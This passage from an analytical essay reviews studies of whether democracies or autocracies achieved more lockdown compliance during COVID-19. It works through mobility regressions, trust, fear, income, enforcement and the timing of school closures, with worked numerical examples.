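Frey also suggested in the press release that autocracies had taken more radical measures because they were "less successful in implementing them", which would make harsh rules a sign of weak compliance. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it creates a problem for the estimates behind it.

### When rules respond to behaviour

The second equation treats stringency as the cause and mobility as the effect. But if governments also tighten the rules because people are still going out, the estimated effect of the rules will be too small.

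Suppose stringency is 60 one week and movement is 25 percent below normal. People are tiring of the rules, so movement would recover to 20 percent below normal the next week if stringency stayed at 60. Instead, the government raises stringency to 80, and movement falls to 27 percent below normal. The extra 20 points of stringency reduced movement by 7 percentage points, or 0.35 per point. A comparison of the two weeks would show a fall of only 2 percentage points, or 0.1 per point.

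If autocracies responded to disobedience in this way more often than democracies, as Frey's explanation implies, part of their shortfall would be an artefact of the method, and their rules would have worked better than estimated. Fixed effects do not correct this, because the problem arises from changes within a country.

Fear creates the opposite error, because the regression attributes the drop in travel to the rules when frightened people would have made some of those cuts anyway. Frey and colleagues did not include case counts in their mobility equation. The date effects account for worldwide alarm, but not for people's reactions to an outbreak in their own country.

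*Protecting Lives and Livelihoods with Early and Tight Lockdowns* shows how large this error could be. Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues (2020) at the International Monetary Fund studied 128 countries from February to mid-July 2020. They included both stringency and daily cases, and left time at home out of their mobility index. A full lockdown reduced movement by about 25 percent after a week. Across all countries, lockdowns and voluntary distancing contributed about equally to the fall in movement. Voluntary distancing contributed more in advanced economies, where more people could work from home or live on savings and benefits.

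Most advanced economies are democracies, so the larger fall in movement in democracies as rules tightened could partly reflect voluntary caution in richer countries. Frey and colleagues allowed the effect of stringency to vary with income, which removes some of this error. Democracies and autocracies with equal incomes could still differ in voluntary caution, for example if people in democracies learned of local outbreaks sooner because journalists could report them. That would be an advantage of democracy, but not greater compliance with the same rules.

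### Diminishing returns

Another possibility is that people everywhere responded to restrictions in the same way, and stricter countries got less from each point of stringency only because they were stricter. Closing schools and workplaces already stops many journeys, so a stay-at-home order added afterwards has fewer left to prevent.

In a hypothetical example, each of the first 50 points of stringency reduces movement by 0.6 percentage points in every country, and each later point reduces it by 0.3. If a democracy goes from 0 to 60 and an autocracy from 0 to 90, movement falls by 33 percentage points in the democracy (50 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.3) and by 42 in the autocracy (50 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.3). That is 0.55 per point in the democracy and 0.47 in the autocracy, or 15 percent less, although people in both countries responded to stringency in the same way. In a straight-line model such as Frey and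 colleagues', this difference would appear as an effect of regime type.

Caselli and colleagues found this kind of curve when they added the square of stringency to their model, which lets the effect of each additional point grow or shrink as rules get stricter. Tightening reduced movement less when the rules were already strict, and the squared term was statistically significant over several time spans. Frey and colleagues' 2020 equation has no such term, so it cannot distinguish diminishing returns from a weaker response in autocracies.

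Two other studies seem to support the objection but are weaker evidence for it. Levy Yeyati and Sartorio found lower compliance in countries with stricter rules. They measured compliance by the gap between the rise in stringency and the fall in workplace movement, with a wider gap meaning lower compliance. If each extra point of stringency reduces movement by less than one point, the gap widens as rules get stricter, so they would have found lower compliance under stricter rules even if every point had the same effect.

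In *Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month*, Joshi and Musalem (2021) found that lockdowns reduced workplace visits less where the rules were already strict. Each additional point of earlier stringency was associated with a drop in visits about 0.5 percentage points smaller. But a smaller drop would be expected even without diminishing returns, because a country that raises its stringency from 60 to 80 tightens its rules less than one that goes from 20 to 80.

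Joshi and Musalem's evidence on fatigue is more relevant. In the median country, workplace movement reached its lowest point 18 days into a lockdown, and four weeks later 30 percent of the reduction had disappeared. The stringency index does not fall when people tire of the rules. Strict rules that were kept for longer would therefore have a weaker average effect per index point, even if people had complied just as well at first. This matters more for the journal version, whose data extend into May, than for the 2020 paper, whose data end in late April.

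Diminishing returns could account for most of the 19 percent shortfall only if autocracies were much stricter than democracies. With peaks of 70 and 80 instead of 60 and 90, the curve in the example produces a shortfall of only 5 percent. Frey and colleagues' first equation cannot show how much stricter autocracies were, because it does not compare levels.

### A test with a different method

Because governments adjust rules to events at home, Fakir and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects a country's rules but should not affect its people's movement in any other way. For each country, they used the average stringency of countries outside its part of the world. They reasoned that governments copied one another, so part of each country's tightening was unrelated to local conditions. They split 127 countries at the median of the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy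 index and estimated the effect of stringency in each half. They used scores from before the pandemic, which avoids the circularity in the 2020 edition.

| Change per point of stringency two weeks earlier | Less democratic half | More democratic half |
|---|---|---|
| Transit stations | −0.52 (0.06) | −0.66 (0.05) |
| Workplaces | −0.55 (0.06) | −0.61 (0.05) |
| Time at home | +0.25 (0.03) | +0.25 (0.02) |

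The shortfall was 21 percent for transit stations, almost the same as in Frey and colleagues' study. It was 10 percent for workplaces and zero for time at home. Even the transit difference, 0.14 with a standard error of about 0.08, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. These results weakly support Frey and colleagues' conclusion but do not confirm it.

The comparison also uses stringency from two weeks earlier, so it may partly measure how long people kept complying rather than how strongly they first responded. Fakir and colleagues found that current stringency had a larger effect on movement (−1.05 per point for transit stations, against −0.62 for stringency two weeks earlier).

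Average stringency abroad is also a flawed instrument because it was similar for most countries on any given date. It therefore varied mainly over time, and alarm was rising over the same period in March 2020. Fakir and colleagues adjusted for the number of days since each country's first case, but this does not remove the effect of worldwide alarm. They did show that movement stayed fairly steady until each country announced or recommended its own lockdown, and fell most sharply after that. This suggests that people responded mainly to news at home, but people who hear of a lockdown learn both that the rules have changed and that the danger is serious.

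### Total movement and infections

A larger effect per point of stringency can accompany a smaller total fall in visits. Fakir and colleagues found that each point reduced visits to transit stations by 0.62 percentage points in countries with high death rates from cardiovascular disease, and by 0.51 in countries with low rates. Yet average visits fell by 35 percent in the first group and by 44 percent in the second. Stricter rules, or people staying at home by choice, can make up for a weaker response to each rule.

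Overall, movement fell slightly more in the more democratic countries. From mid-February to the end of July 2020, visits to transit stations averaged 41 percent below normal in the more democratic half of Fakir and colleagues' sample and 38 percent below in the less democratic half. Workplace visits fell by 31 and 24 percent respectively, while time at home rose by almost the same amount in both halves. These raw averages come from phone owners and exclude China. They give no sign that autocracies' stricter rules made up for weaker compliance by reducing movement more overall, but they cannot show how much regime type contributed.

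Reducing movement is only a means of reducing infection. The press release described autocracies as less effective "in responding to Covid-19", a broader claim than a study of travel can support. Caselli and colleagues found that as rules became stricter, each additional step reduced movement less but infections more. They suggested that closing schools alone may prevent too few contacts to slow an epidemic, while adding workplace closures and stay-at-home orders can bring it under control. If so, an autocracy that raised the stringency of its rules from 70 to 86 might have shown little further drop in movement in Google's data while substantially reducing infections.

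Fakir and colleagues found that restrictions reduced movement more in poorer countries but slowed the epidemic more in richer ones. They suggested that some migrant workers had left cities for their home villages before lockdowns took effect, and noted that people who stay at home can still infect those who live with or near them. Stricter rules also slowed the epidemic more in the more democratic half of the sample. This agrees with the results on movement but rests on poorer data. They measured the epidemic by the growth in the ratios of cases and deaths to tests, which they could calculate for only about 80 countries, and they warned that countries differed in whom they tested and how they counted deaths.

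## 2020 to 2024: why people stayed at home

Frey and colleagues found that the same rules reduced movement about 20 percent less in autocracies, but this does not show that democracy itself made the difference. Democracies also tend to be richer, and their people may trust the government more or learn sooner that an outbreak is dangerous. Other researchers studied trust, fear, income and enforcement separately to find out what made people stay at home. Many studied a single country or only democracies, so regime type could not explain the differences they found.

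### Trust in government

In *Trust as state capacity*, Besley and Dray (2022) explain how trust could produce compliance. In their model, the government knows whether a burdensome policy is needed, but citizens do not. Citizens are willing to do their part if they believe the policy is worthwhile, but complying is a greater burden for some than for others.

Let *p* be the probability, in citizens' eyes, that the policy is needed. If it is, it brings a benefit *B*, and if it is not, a loss *L*. Its expected value is *V* = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The cost of complying is spread evenly across the population from 0 to *E*, and anyone who disobeys expects a penalty *F*. People comply if *V* + *F* is at least as large as their own cost, so

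share complying = (*V* + *F*) / *E*,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

Trust enters through *p*. Suppose people start out thinking that a lockdown is as likely to be needed as not. If they believe their government makes the right decision 90 percent of the time, its order raises *p* to 0.9. If they believe it is right only half the time, the order tells them nothing and *p* stays at 0.5. With invented values of *B* = 60, *L* = 40 and *E* = 100, the model gives:

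| | Trusted government | Distrusted government |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the lockdown is needed (*p*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected value (*V*) | 50 | 10 |
| Compliance with a penalty of 20 | 70% | 30% |
| Penalty needed for 70% compliance | 20 | 60 |

The distrusted government can get the same compliance, but only with a penalty three times as heavy.

Besley and Dray trace trust partly to political institutions. Self-interested politicians are more likely to choose the right policy if the truth may come out later and they value staying in office. Elections, a free press and public inquiries help create those conditions, so democracy could produce compliance partly through trust. But Besley and Dray note that a closed group of experts could also decide who keeps office. Accountability is what matters in their model, and a government might have some of it without competitive elections.

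Besley and Dray tested the link between trust and compliance with a British survey that questioned people in May 2020 and again in February and March 2021. Just over half of the respondents said they complied fully with social distancing. The share was 2.0 percentage points higher among people who rated their trust in the government at 5 or more out of 10 than among otherwise similar people with less trust. When Besley and Dray compared the answers that the same 12,297 people gave at the two dates, the difference associated with trust was 3.6 points. For downloading the health service's contact-tracing app, it was 6.5 points.

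These differences are small and based on self-reports. Comparing each person's answers over time removes the effect of permanent differences in character, but it does not show whether trust or compliance changed first. Someone who had tired of the rules might have lost trust in the government for that reason. The journal version, *Trust and state effectiveness* (Besley and Dray, 2024), also argues that people comply more readily when they are convinced of a policy's merits.

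Phone data avoid the problem of self-reporting. Bargain and Aminjonov (2020) used them in *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19* to study 233 regions in 19 European countries from 16 February to 5 April 2020. They measured trust with a 2016 survey, so the pandemic could not have affected the answers. A region's score was the share of its respondents whose trust in politicians was above their country's average. The scores averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

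Movement was similar in trusting and distrustful regions before the lockdowns, but after mid-March it fell further in the trusting ones. Bargain and Aminjonov compared each region before and after 15 March and tested whether the change was larger where trust was higher. They controlled for the previous day's deaths and for the possibility that unemployment and population density mattered more once the lockdowns had begun. The estimated effect of trust on visits to shops and leisure sites was −8.5 (standard error 3.1). This means that a region one standard deviation more trusting reduced its visits by a further 0.85 percentage points, about 2 percent of the average fall. There was no such gap in visits to grocery shops and pharmacies, which most governments allowed.

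They also estimated how trust changed the effect of the rules. Each point of stringency reduced visits by 0.42 percentage points in a region one standard deviation below average in trust, and by 0.45 in a region one standard deviation above. The difference is 6 percent, less than a third of the gap that Frey and colleagues found between regimes. Trust may vary more between countries than between regions of the same country, so it could explain more of the gap than this suggests, but the European data cannot be used to estimate how much.

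The effect of trust was larger under strict rules than under mild ones. Bargain and Aminjonov concluded that distrust never made people more careful, even under the mildest rules, but this depends on the version of their model. In one version, people in trusting regions moved slightly more than others when the rules were mild, as would happen if distrustful people took their own precautions. This difference disappeared when every country had equal weight. In *How confidence in health care systems affects mobility and compliance* (2020), Chan, Brumpton and colleagues similarly asked whether people with little faith in their hospitals reacted more strongly to the pandemic.

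The margins of error in the regional study are probably too narrow, because they don't seem to allow for how closely one day in a region resembles the next. The study also doesn't control for income or the share of jobs that people can do from home. If trusting regions have more office workers, part of the effect attributed to trust is due to the kind of work people do there.

Still, the regional comparison helps in judging democracy's role because people in the same country lived under the same government and mostly the same rules. Those in more trusting regions stayed at home a little more, which regime type cannot explain. Trust explains the difference between regimes only if democracies have more of it. Kleinfeld's evidence that many Chinese trusted their government and many Italians did not casts doubt on a simple link between democracy and trust. So does Besley and Dray's finding that,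 across about 100 countries, generations that placed more value on personal autonomy, equality and free speech had less confidence in their government. Democracy may strengthen trust by making governments accountable and weaken it by encouraging people to question authority.

### Fear of infection

Many people would have stayed at home without any order. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, measured how many by comparing American businesses on either side of a legal boundary. In spring 2020, Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the border in Iowa, never had one. The four towns share a local economy, so their residents heard much the same news and had similar reasons to be afraid.

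Goolsbee and Syverson used data from the phones of about 45 million people to track visits to 2.25 million businesses from 1 March to 16 May. Visits fell by about 60 percent between early March and the low point in mid-April. When they compared each business before and after a stay-at-home order, the order seemed to cut visits by about half. When they instead compared businesses in the same commuting area in the same week, the estimated effect shrank to a little over 7 percent.

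They describe this as 7 of the 60 percentage points. But the regression is in logarithms, and on that scale the total fall was about 0.9 and the effect of an order about 0.07, so orders accounted for closer to 8 percent of the decline than 12 percent. The estimate was almost the same in areas where one side never had an order and in areas where both sides issued orders at different times. Lifting an order raised visits by about 5 percent.

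Several other results point to fear as the main cause. Visits fell more in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, even among counties in the same commuting area. Taken at face value, this relationship implies that the rise in deaths would account for about half of the total decline. Customers also avoided large, busy shops more than small, quiet ones in the same industry, although legal orders gave them no reason to make that distinction.

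The estimate covers only the stay-at-home order. By then, schools had closed and many other restrictions applied on both sides of the boundary. An order in Illinois may also have alarmed people in Iowa, in which case the comparison misses part of its effect. These points help explain why Caselli and colleagues, who studied whole packages of restrictions, attributed about half of the fall in movement to the rules, rather than a tenth.

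Maloney and Taskin, in *Determinants of Social Distancing and Economic Activity during COVID-19*, also concluded that voluntary action had a far larger effect than the rules in the United States. For other countries, they related Google's mobility data to each country's reported cases and restrictions. In a summary for the World Bank, *Social distancing is driven mostly by voluntary demobilization*, they report that movement fell almost as much in Sweden, which had few restrictions, as in the United States. Swedish cinemas lost nearly all their revenue long before the government restricted gatherings of more than 50 people, even though distributors were still releasing films.

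Japan was the exception among the seven countries Maloney and Taskin examined closely, because people there reacted little to rising cases. The state of emergency of 7 April was weak. Maloney and Taskin suggest that employees feared looking lazy if they stayed away while their colleagues came in. If so, an order to close offices would have helped even people who already wanted to stay at home, because nobody would have had to be the first to stay away. A rule that works by coordinating people needs little enforcement, but in a regression its effect looks the same as obedience.

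If people in democracies hear of outbreaks sooner, fear could reduce their movement more than it does in autocracies. However, none of these studies compared how people reacted to cases under each type of regime, and all of them relied on official case counts, which are least reliable where governments conceal the most.

### Who could afford to stay at home

People who live on what they earn each day are less able to afford staying home. Maloney and Taskin found that rising cases reduced movement by similar amounts in lower-middle-income and high-income countries, but not at all in the poorest countries. Official restrictions also did little there, and only closing public transport had any visible effect, since it stops people from travelling whether or not they agree with the rule. Phone data mostly cover better-off people, so the true reaction in these countries was probably no larger than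 the data show.

Informal work, meaning jobs without a contract or social insurance, makes the problem worse because the state has no payroll through which to compensate people. LSE's *When we talk about state capacity to deal with covid* (2022) gives this as a possible reason why Peru, a democracy, fared so badly. In terms of Besley and Dray's model, a labourer with no savings faces a higher cost of complying (*E*). If trust and the penalty stayed the same, doubling *E* from 100 to 200 would halve compliance with the trusted government's lockdown from 70 to 35 percent.

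Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022), in *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, looked for an effect of income in infection data. They studied eight kinds of restriction in 40 countries from February to May 2020. They estimated the average effect of each restriction on transmission, and a single adjustment for each country that made all its restrictions more or less effective than average. They then related that adjustment to 12 country characteristics.

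Restrictions reduced transmission more in countries with higher incomes, more effective governments, more health spending and older populations. They worked less well where more people had informal jobs, lived in large households or lived close together. They were among the most effective in Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland, and among the least effective in Singapore, South Africa and France. Singapore and France are rich, so income is far from a complete explanation. The characteristics were also so correlated that Banholzer and colleagues tested them mainly one at a time, and they did not test regime type. Their result on government effectiveness is therefore equally compatible with an advantage for competent states, rich states or democracies.

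The largest study to split countries by poverty found the opposite for movement, with restrictions having a larger effect in poorer countries. In Fakir and colleagues' sample of 127 countries, each additional point of stringency reduced visits to transit stations by 0.68 percentage points in the poorer half and 0.55 in the richer half. For workplaces, the figures were 0.62 and 0.49.

One reason for caution is how the countries were divided into halves. Only about 113 countries had poverty figures, yet the comparison includes all 127. The group sizes imply that the other 14 or so went into the poorer half, although a country without poverty data need not be poor. Similarly, about six countries without a democracy score ended up in the more democratic half. The problem is worse in the comparison by education, where nearly 50 countries had no data.

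If the finding holds, the most likely explanation is that people in richer countries had already cut back on travel. Fakir and colleagues report that average stringency was similar in developed and developing countries, but that transit visits fell by 40 percent in developed countries and 34 percent in developing ones. Suppose caution reduces travel by 25 percent in a rich country and the rules reduce it by another 15 percentage points, while in a poor country caution reduces it by 10 percent and the rules by another 24 points. The rules then have a larger effect in the poor country, even though travel falls less there overall.

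Democracies are richer on average. Income can therefore explain why movement fell more in democracies at the same stringency only if rules reduce movement more in rich countries, where more people can afford to obey them. Banholzer and colleagues' results on infections suggest that this is the case. If rules instead reduce movement less in rich countries, allowing for income should widen the democracies' lead. The evidence on movement is too inconsistent to show which is true.

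### Police, soldiers and penalties

A government that people don't trust can threaten punishment instead. Besley and Dray compared European countries and the United States using CoronaNet, a database that records whether each policy was mandatory. Denmark and Sweden, where trust was high, used voluntary measures the most. Italy and many low-trust countries in eastern Europe did not use them.

That choice alone could produce a larger effect per point of stringency in trusting countries. Nationwide advice to stay at home adds 3.7 points to the stringency index, and an order with the usual exceptions adds 7.4. If Danes followed the advice as closely as Italians followed the order, each Danish point would appear twice as effective. The regression would correctly show that Denmark needed fewer points, but it would not show that the same order would have worked twice as well there.

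Democracies could also enforce lockdowns harshly. Reiersen, Romero-Hernández and Adán-González (2022), in *Government Reactions, Citizens' Responses, and COVID-19 around the World*, describe how Spain used police and soldiers to keep people at home in spring 2020 and banned even walks in the mountains. The government declared a state of emergency and limited the work of parliament. Spain's Constitutional Court didn't rule the confinement unconstitutional until July 2021. Courts and elections didn't prevent strict enforcement during the first wave, though they may have restrained it later.

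It is hard to tell how much policing reduced movement. Spain had one of the world's worst outbreaks at the time, so people there had good reason to stay home even without police. Maloney and Taskin found that rules had large effects on movement in South Africa, Italy and Britain. South Africa sent soldiers onto the streets, but Britain relied on police and fines, so rules could have a large effect without soldiers. However, Frey and colleagues found that the same rules reduced movement more in countries with larger armed forces, mainly for non-essential trips.

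Uganda, an electoral autocracy in V-Dem's data, imposed a night curfew and used soldiers as well as police to enforce its lockdown. Yet Blair, Curtice, Dow and Grossman, political scientists who studied compliance there, emphasised credibility. In EGAP's *COVID-19 Governance Series*, they argued that citizens must be able to trust what their own leaders and local health officials tell them, and warned foreign donors not to undermine that trust. They also pointed out that "the state" consists of many organisations. A Ugandan might believe the health ministry and fear the police, and a survey question about trust in "the government" cannot distinguish between these attitudes.

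In Bangladesh, another electoral autocracy, threats were not enough to keep people at home without food relief. Fakir and colleagues cite research showing that most people's compliance depended on whether the government distributed relief. The government largely failed to provide it, and the lockdown effectively collapsed. They also cite research from India that likewise found food policy was crucial to compliance.

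Police violence may even fail to increase compliance. In the worked example above, raising the penalty from 20 to 40 adds 20 percentage points to compliance with the trusted government's lockdown. But if beatings at checkpoints led people to doubt the government's motives, so that *p* fell from 0.9 to 0.7, *V* would fall from 50 to 30, cancelling the gain. Besley and Dray's model does not include this reaction, and measuring it would require surveys from the same places before and after police began to use force.

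### Less movement, more deaths

Cepaluni, Dorsch and Branyiczki (2022) studied 106 countries during the first 100 days of the pandemic. They found that democracies had 71 percent more deaths per person than autocracies, after adjusting for exposure to the virus, and adopted milder policies. Similar policies also reduced deaths less in more democratic countries, which seems odd if people in democracies obeyed at least as well. The researchers suggested this was because democracies had introduced the policies late and their citizens were more disobedient.

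Locking down late could by itself produce the result. Suppose a democracy locks down when 800 people a day are catching the virus, and its people comply well, so new infections then fall by 5 percent a day. An autocracy locks down at 100 infections a day, but its people comply less, so infections fall by only 3 percent a day. From then on, the democracy has about 16,000 infections (800 / 0.05), almost five times the autocracy's 3,300 (100 / 0.03), despite its better compliance. Before any restrictions, England's cases grew by 21 percent a day. At that rate, a delay of 11 days turns 100 daily infections into 800.

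The short study period is also a limitation. The policy data ran to 9 April 2020, and people who died of COVID-19 had typically caught it about three weeks earlier. Most deaths by that date therefore came from infections before 20 March, when many lockdowns had barely begun. Over such a short period, the number of deaths depends heavily on how far the virus had spread before governments acted, and is a poor measure of how well people obeyed. Cepaluni and colleagues report that a follow-up to September 2020 confirmed the lower death rates in autocracies. This answers the objection for death rates, but not for the effectiveness of similar policies.

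They also checked whether autocracies were hiding deaths, by adjusting for government transparency, the quality of death registration and testing capacity. The relationship between democracy and deaths hardly changed. This makes it less likely that concealment explains the whole relationship, but these indicators can only predict where deaths were probably missing, so adjusting for them does not add the missing deaths to the count.

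The evidence for greater disobedience is thinner. Cepaluni and colleagues cite the Canadian truckers' protests of early 2022 in their summary, but protests are a poor guide to compliance. They are easiest to see where they are legal, and a country can have noisy protests while most people stay at home. The mobility data, though flawed, measure behaviour more directly and suggest there was less disobedience.

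Fakir and colleagues, by contrast, found that restrictions did more to slow the epidemic in the more democratic half of their sample. A given fall in transit visits slowed the growth of deaths relative to tests about twice as much there. They studied growth, while Cepaluni and colleagues studied the level of deaths, which also reflects what happened before the lockdown. A democracy that acted late could therefore have many deaths even if its lockdown slowed their growth.

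Democracy may also combine features that have opposing effects. Reiersen and colleagues compared deaths up to November 2021 in 98 countries, examining two parts of the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index separately. Countries with freer and fairer elections had more deaths, while those with a stronger democratic political culture, meaning broad support for democracy and little support for a strongman leader, had fewer. Countries with higher trust in government also had fewer deaths. Vaccination had affected the totals by November 2021, so the study cannot isolate behaviour during lockdowns. But its results could explain why a single democracy score might appear beneficial in one study and harmful in another, depending on which feature varies most in the sample.

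### Whether compliance lasted

Movement recovered before many governments lifted their rules. Joshi and Musalem found that lockdowns lost some of their effect on workplace visits within weeks. *Motivations and Limits for COVID-19 Policy Compliance in Germany and Switzerland* reports that compliance also declined in Norway and Germany, based on surveys that followed people through the spring of 2020. Many commentators called this "pandemic fatigue".

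People might go out more because they are tired of the rules, because they have run out of money, or because cases are falling and the danger is smaller. In the United States, visits to businesses passed their low point in mid-April 2020, while most stay-at-home orders were still in force. Goolsbee and Syverson found that deaths had kept customers away far more than orders had, so some customers could have returned because they were less afraid, even if they were no more tired of the rules.

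Fakir and colleagues' estimates seem at first to show compliance draining away within a month. They estimated the effect of stringency at different delays:

| Stringency measured | Change in transit visits per point |
|---|---|
| Same day | −1.05 |
| 7 days earlier | −0.88 |
| 14 days earlier | −0.62 |
| 21 days earlier | −0.35 |
| 28 days earlier | −0.11 |

But these figures do not measure how people behaved under constant rules, because governments may have tightened or relaxed their rules during the 28 days. The stringency of rules 28 days earlier would then predict movement poorly even if everyone had obeyed throughout. To detect fatigue, a study would need to compare movement in, say, the second and eighth weeks of an unchanged lockdown, with the number of cases held constant.

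In theory, compliance could fade faster under either kind of regime. People who obey for fear of punishment should keep obeying as long as the police keep checking, but a poor state may not be able to keep checking for months. Compliance based on trust in the government could last without policing, but Besley and Dray point out that people revise their trust once they can judge whether a policy was justified. If a lockdown came to seem needless, people would comply less with the next one. Norway, Germany and the United States are all democracies, so the declines in compliance there cannot show which effect was stronger.

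## 2022 to 2025: later studies of speed and stringency

By 2022 researchers had better records of when governments had acted, and several extended their samples to almost every country, but they still disagreed. Some found that democracies locked down sooner than autocracies, others found that regime type made almost no difference, and one concluded that democracy had made lockdowns slower and milder.

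### Elections and expert advice

In *Precaution and proportionality in pandemic politics*, Cronert (2022) described the early response as a choice between two strategies. Under a precautionary strategy, a government imposes burdens on the whole population before it knows how serious the threat is. Under a proportional strategy, it starts by isolating infected or vulnerable people and keeps measures such as school closures in reserve.

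Cronert expected politicians to prefer precaution, because voters may blame them for deaths, and health officials to prefer proportionality, because they weigh the drawbacks of each measure. In Denmark, where the two groups normally work together well, they clashed early in the pandemic. The health authorities wanted to proceed step by step, while the politicians wanted to avoid an outbreak like Italy's, whatever that required.

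The first prediction is that governments close schools sooner where leaders face competitive elections, because autocrats answer to a smaller group of supporters, such as army officers. The second is that governments close schools later where a professional civil service has a say, because they can test and trace instead, their officials argue for waiting, and their leaders can defend themselves by citing expert advice if things go wrong.

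The first prediction depends on voters rewarding early restrictions. Cronert cites research in which western Europeans who had already experienced a lockdown reported 4 percent stronger support for the prime minister's party than those who had not. In May 2020, clear majorities in 14 of 16 countries surveyed were not comfortable sending their children back to school. But both findings describe opinion after lockdowns had begun, and in early March leaders could only guess what that opinion would be.

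Pulejo and Querubín (2020) found milder lockdowns near elections, which points to the opposite incentive. The difference was mainly in measures likely to hurt the economy. Both arguments could hold if voters notice the harm from closed factories more than the harm from closed schools, but elections would then speed up only some restrictions.

Cronert illustrates the theory with four countries. El Salvador held competitive elections but had a weak civil service. On 11 March 2020 its president, Nayib Bukele, announced a three-week school closure before the country had confirmed a case, arguing that if Italy and Germany were unprepared, El Salvador was much less ready. Egypt had a similarly weak administration and was far less democratic. On 9 March its education minister said that closing schools would imply there was a pandemic, which he denied, and would hurt the stock exchange and tourism.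 Egypt closed its schools 30 days after its first case.

Singapore, with little democracy but a very capable civil service, began screening travellers from Wuhan on 2 January but kept its schools open for 75 days after its first case. Britain, a democracy with a capable civil service, was among the first countries in Europe to test and trace but among the last to close schools. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, later told members of parliament that he had not pressed for a change of course sooner because everyone was telling him the alternative would be far worse in the winter, and he was afraid of being wrong.

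These cases illustrate the theory but are weak evidence for it. Bukele had marched soldiers into the legislature a month earlier, so he is a poor example of a leader disciplined by accountability. The contrast between El Salvador and Egypt also depends on counting days from each country's first case. Egypt closed its schools only a few calendar days after El Salvador.

### School closures in 170 countries

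For the statistical test, Cronert counted days from 28 January 2020, the day after China, Hong Kong and Mongolia had closed their schools, and excluded those three. The outcome was the first day on which a government ordered or advised schools to close, even in a single region. Cronert compared the Oxford tracker's dates with UNESCO's and checked the original sources where they disagreed. Of the 170 countries, only Nicaragua had neither ordered nor advised closures by 7 April.

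Cronert used a Cox model stratified by the date of each country's first confirmed case, so each country that closes its schools is compared only with countries that had their first case on the same day and have not yet closed theirs. He also adjusted for world region, the daily number of confirmed cases, the share of other countries in the region with at least one case, and weekends. He measured democracy with V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index for 2019, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. Government effectiveness is measured on the same scale with a World Bank score for the quality and independence of the civil service and the quality of public services.

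| | Democracy | Government effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio for one more point | About 1.35 | 0.68 |
| Comparison of a low and a high score (25th and 75th percentiles) | Turkey and Chile | Egypt and Italy |
| Difference in expected time to closure | 8 to 11 days sooner | About 8 days later |
| The same difference where the other score is low | 12 to 16 days sooner | 4 to 6 days later |
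| The same difference where the other score is high | 5 to 7 days sooner | 13 to 14 days later |

On any given day, a country one point more democratic than another was therefore about 35 percent more likely to close its schools, if both had equally effective governments. But democracies tend to have more effective governments, and a country one point higher on both scales was about 8 percent less likely to close its schools on a given day (1.35 × 0.68 = 0.92). A country five points higher on both was about a third less likely (0.92⁵ = 0.66). By this estimate, a democracy with a capable civil service closed its schools at roughly the same time as an autocracy with a poor one. Cronert's result supports the claim that elections speed up closures, but it does not show that the well-run democracies of western Europe acted quickly.

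Adding income, hospital beds, urbanisation and the age of the population to the model, or leaving out any one country, hardly changed the estimate for democracy. Cronert also replaced the democracy score with separate measures of electoral competition, based mainly on the size of the largest party, and participation, based on turnout and referendums. Only competition predicted faster closures. The model implies that a country like Spain, where both are high, would close its schools 4 to 7 days sooner than one like Iran, where both are low. A country like Belarus, where many people vote but the outcome is not in doubt, would take as long as Iran or slightly longer.

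This is better evidence for the electoral motive than a single democracy score could give, because it separates electoral competition from other features that democracies share. But competitive elections usually come with a free press, which may also push a government to act, and Cronert's comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

Cronert found a similar clue about the civil service. Officials' influence over policy delayed school closures and weakened the effect of democracy, while their professionalism mattered less. The study found little support for the argument about veto points, since neither a general index of political constraints, nor a presidential system, nor strong regional governments made a significant difference to the timing. *Qualitative comparative analysis of policies implemented by 26 European countries* (2024) supports the argument more, finding that countries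 with few effective parties and a majority government were more inclined to impose lockdowns. That study compared how concentrated power was within democracies, and a majority government may have found it easier to agree on a lockdown even if constraints did not delay school closures worldwide.

School closures are also relatively easy for democracies, because governments routinely cancel classes for bad weather and few constitutions protect the school calendar. If entrenched rights slow democracies down, as Cheibub and colleagues argued, the delay should appear in measures that restrict personal liberty more directly. Cronert's results for other measures, from 146 to 160 countries, partly support this. The hazard ratios for workplace closures, bans on events and gatherings, public transport closures and limits on internal movement were generally similar to those for schools, though less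 precise. The exception was stay-at-home orders, which more democratic countries were no faster to issue. Countries with more effective governments introduced testing, tracing and other less disruptive health measures sooner, as the theory predicts.

### A search through 3,696 models

An event history analysis of 186 countries, published in 2023, reached a different conclusion. The researchers expected democracies to be slow to restrict freedoms because of their commitment to civil liberties, and quick to support incomes because of their commitment to welfare, but the results supported neither expectation.

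The study used the Oxford tracker's records up to June 2021 for eight restrictions (every component of the stringency index except public information campaigns) and three kinds of economic support. It measured time from 30 January 2020, when the WHO declared an emergency. It compared electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies with liberal democracies.

Their main method was a competing-risks model, which accounts for how strict a government's measure was as well as when it came. Suppose one government closes all its schools on 12 March, while another advises schools to close on 5 March and orders it on 16 March. A model that counts any action ranks the second government as faster. The competing-risks model treats advice and full closure as rival outcomes, so the second government counts as quick to give advice and the first as quick to impose a full closure. If autocracies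 were more decisive, they should have gone straight to the strictest levels more often.

They did not. Most of the differences were small and statistically insignificant, and the exceptions pointed in both directions:

- Closed autocracies were quicker to close all but essential workplaces.
- All three less democratic types were slower to ban public events.
- Electoral democracies and electoral autocracies were both quicker than liberal democracies to limit gatherings to 10 people or fewer.
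- Electoral democracies were slightly quicker to issue stay-at-home orders with the usual exceptions.

Two further differences, for the strictest stay-at-home orders and for total travel bans, were very large but were based on too few cases to be reliable. On economic support, less democratic governments were slower to offer narrow debt relief, but not broad debt relief or income support. They seemed slower to pass stimulus packages until the researchers adjusted for other differences between countries.

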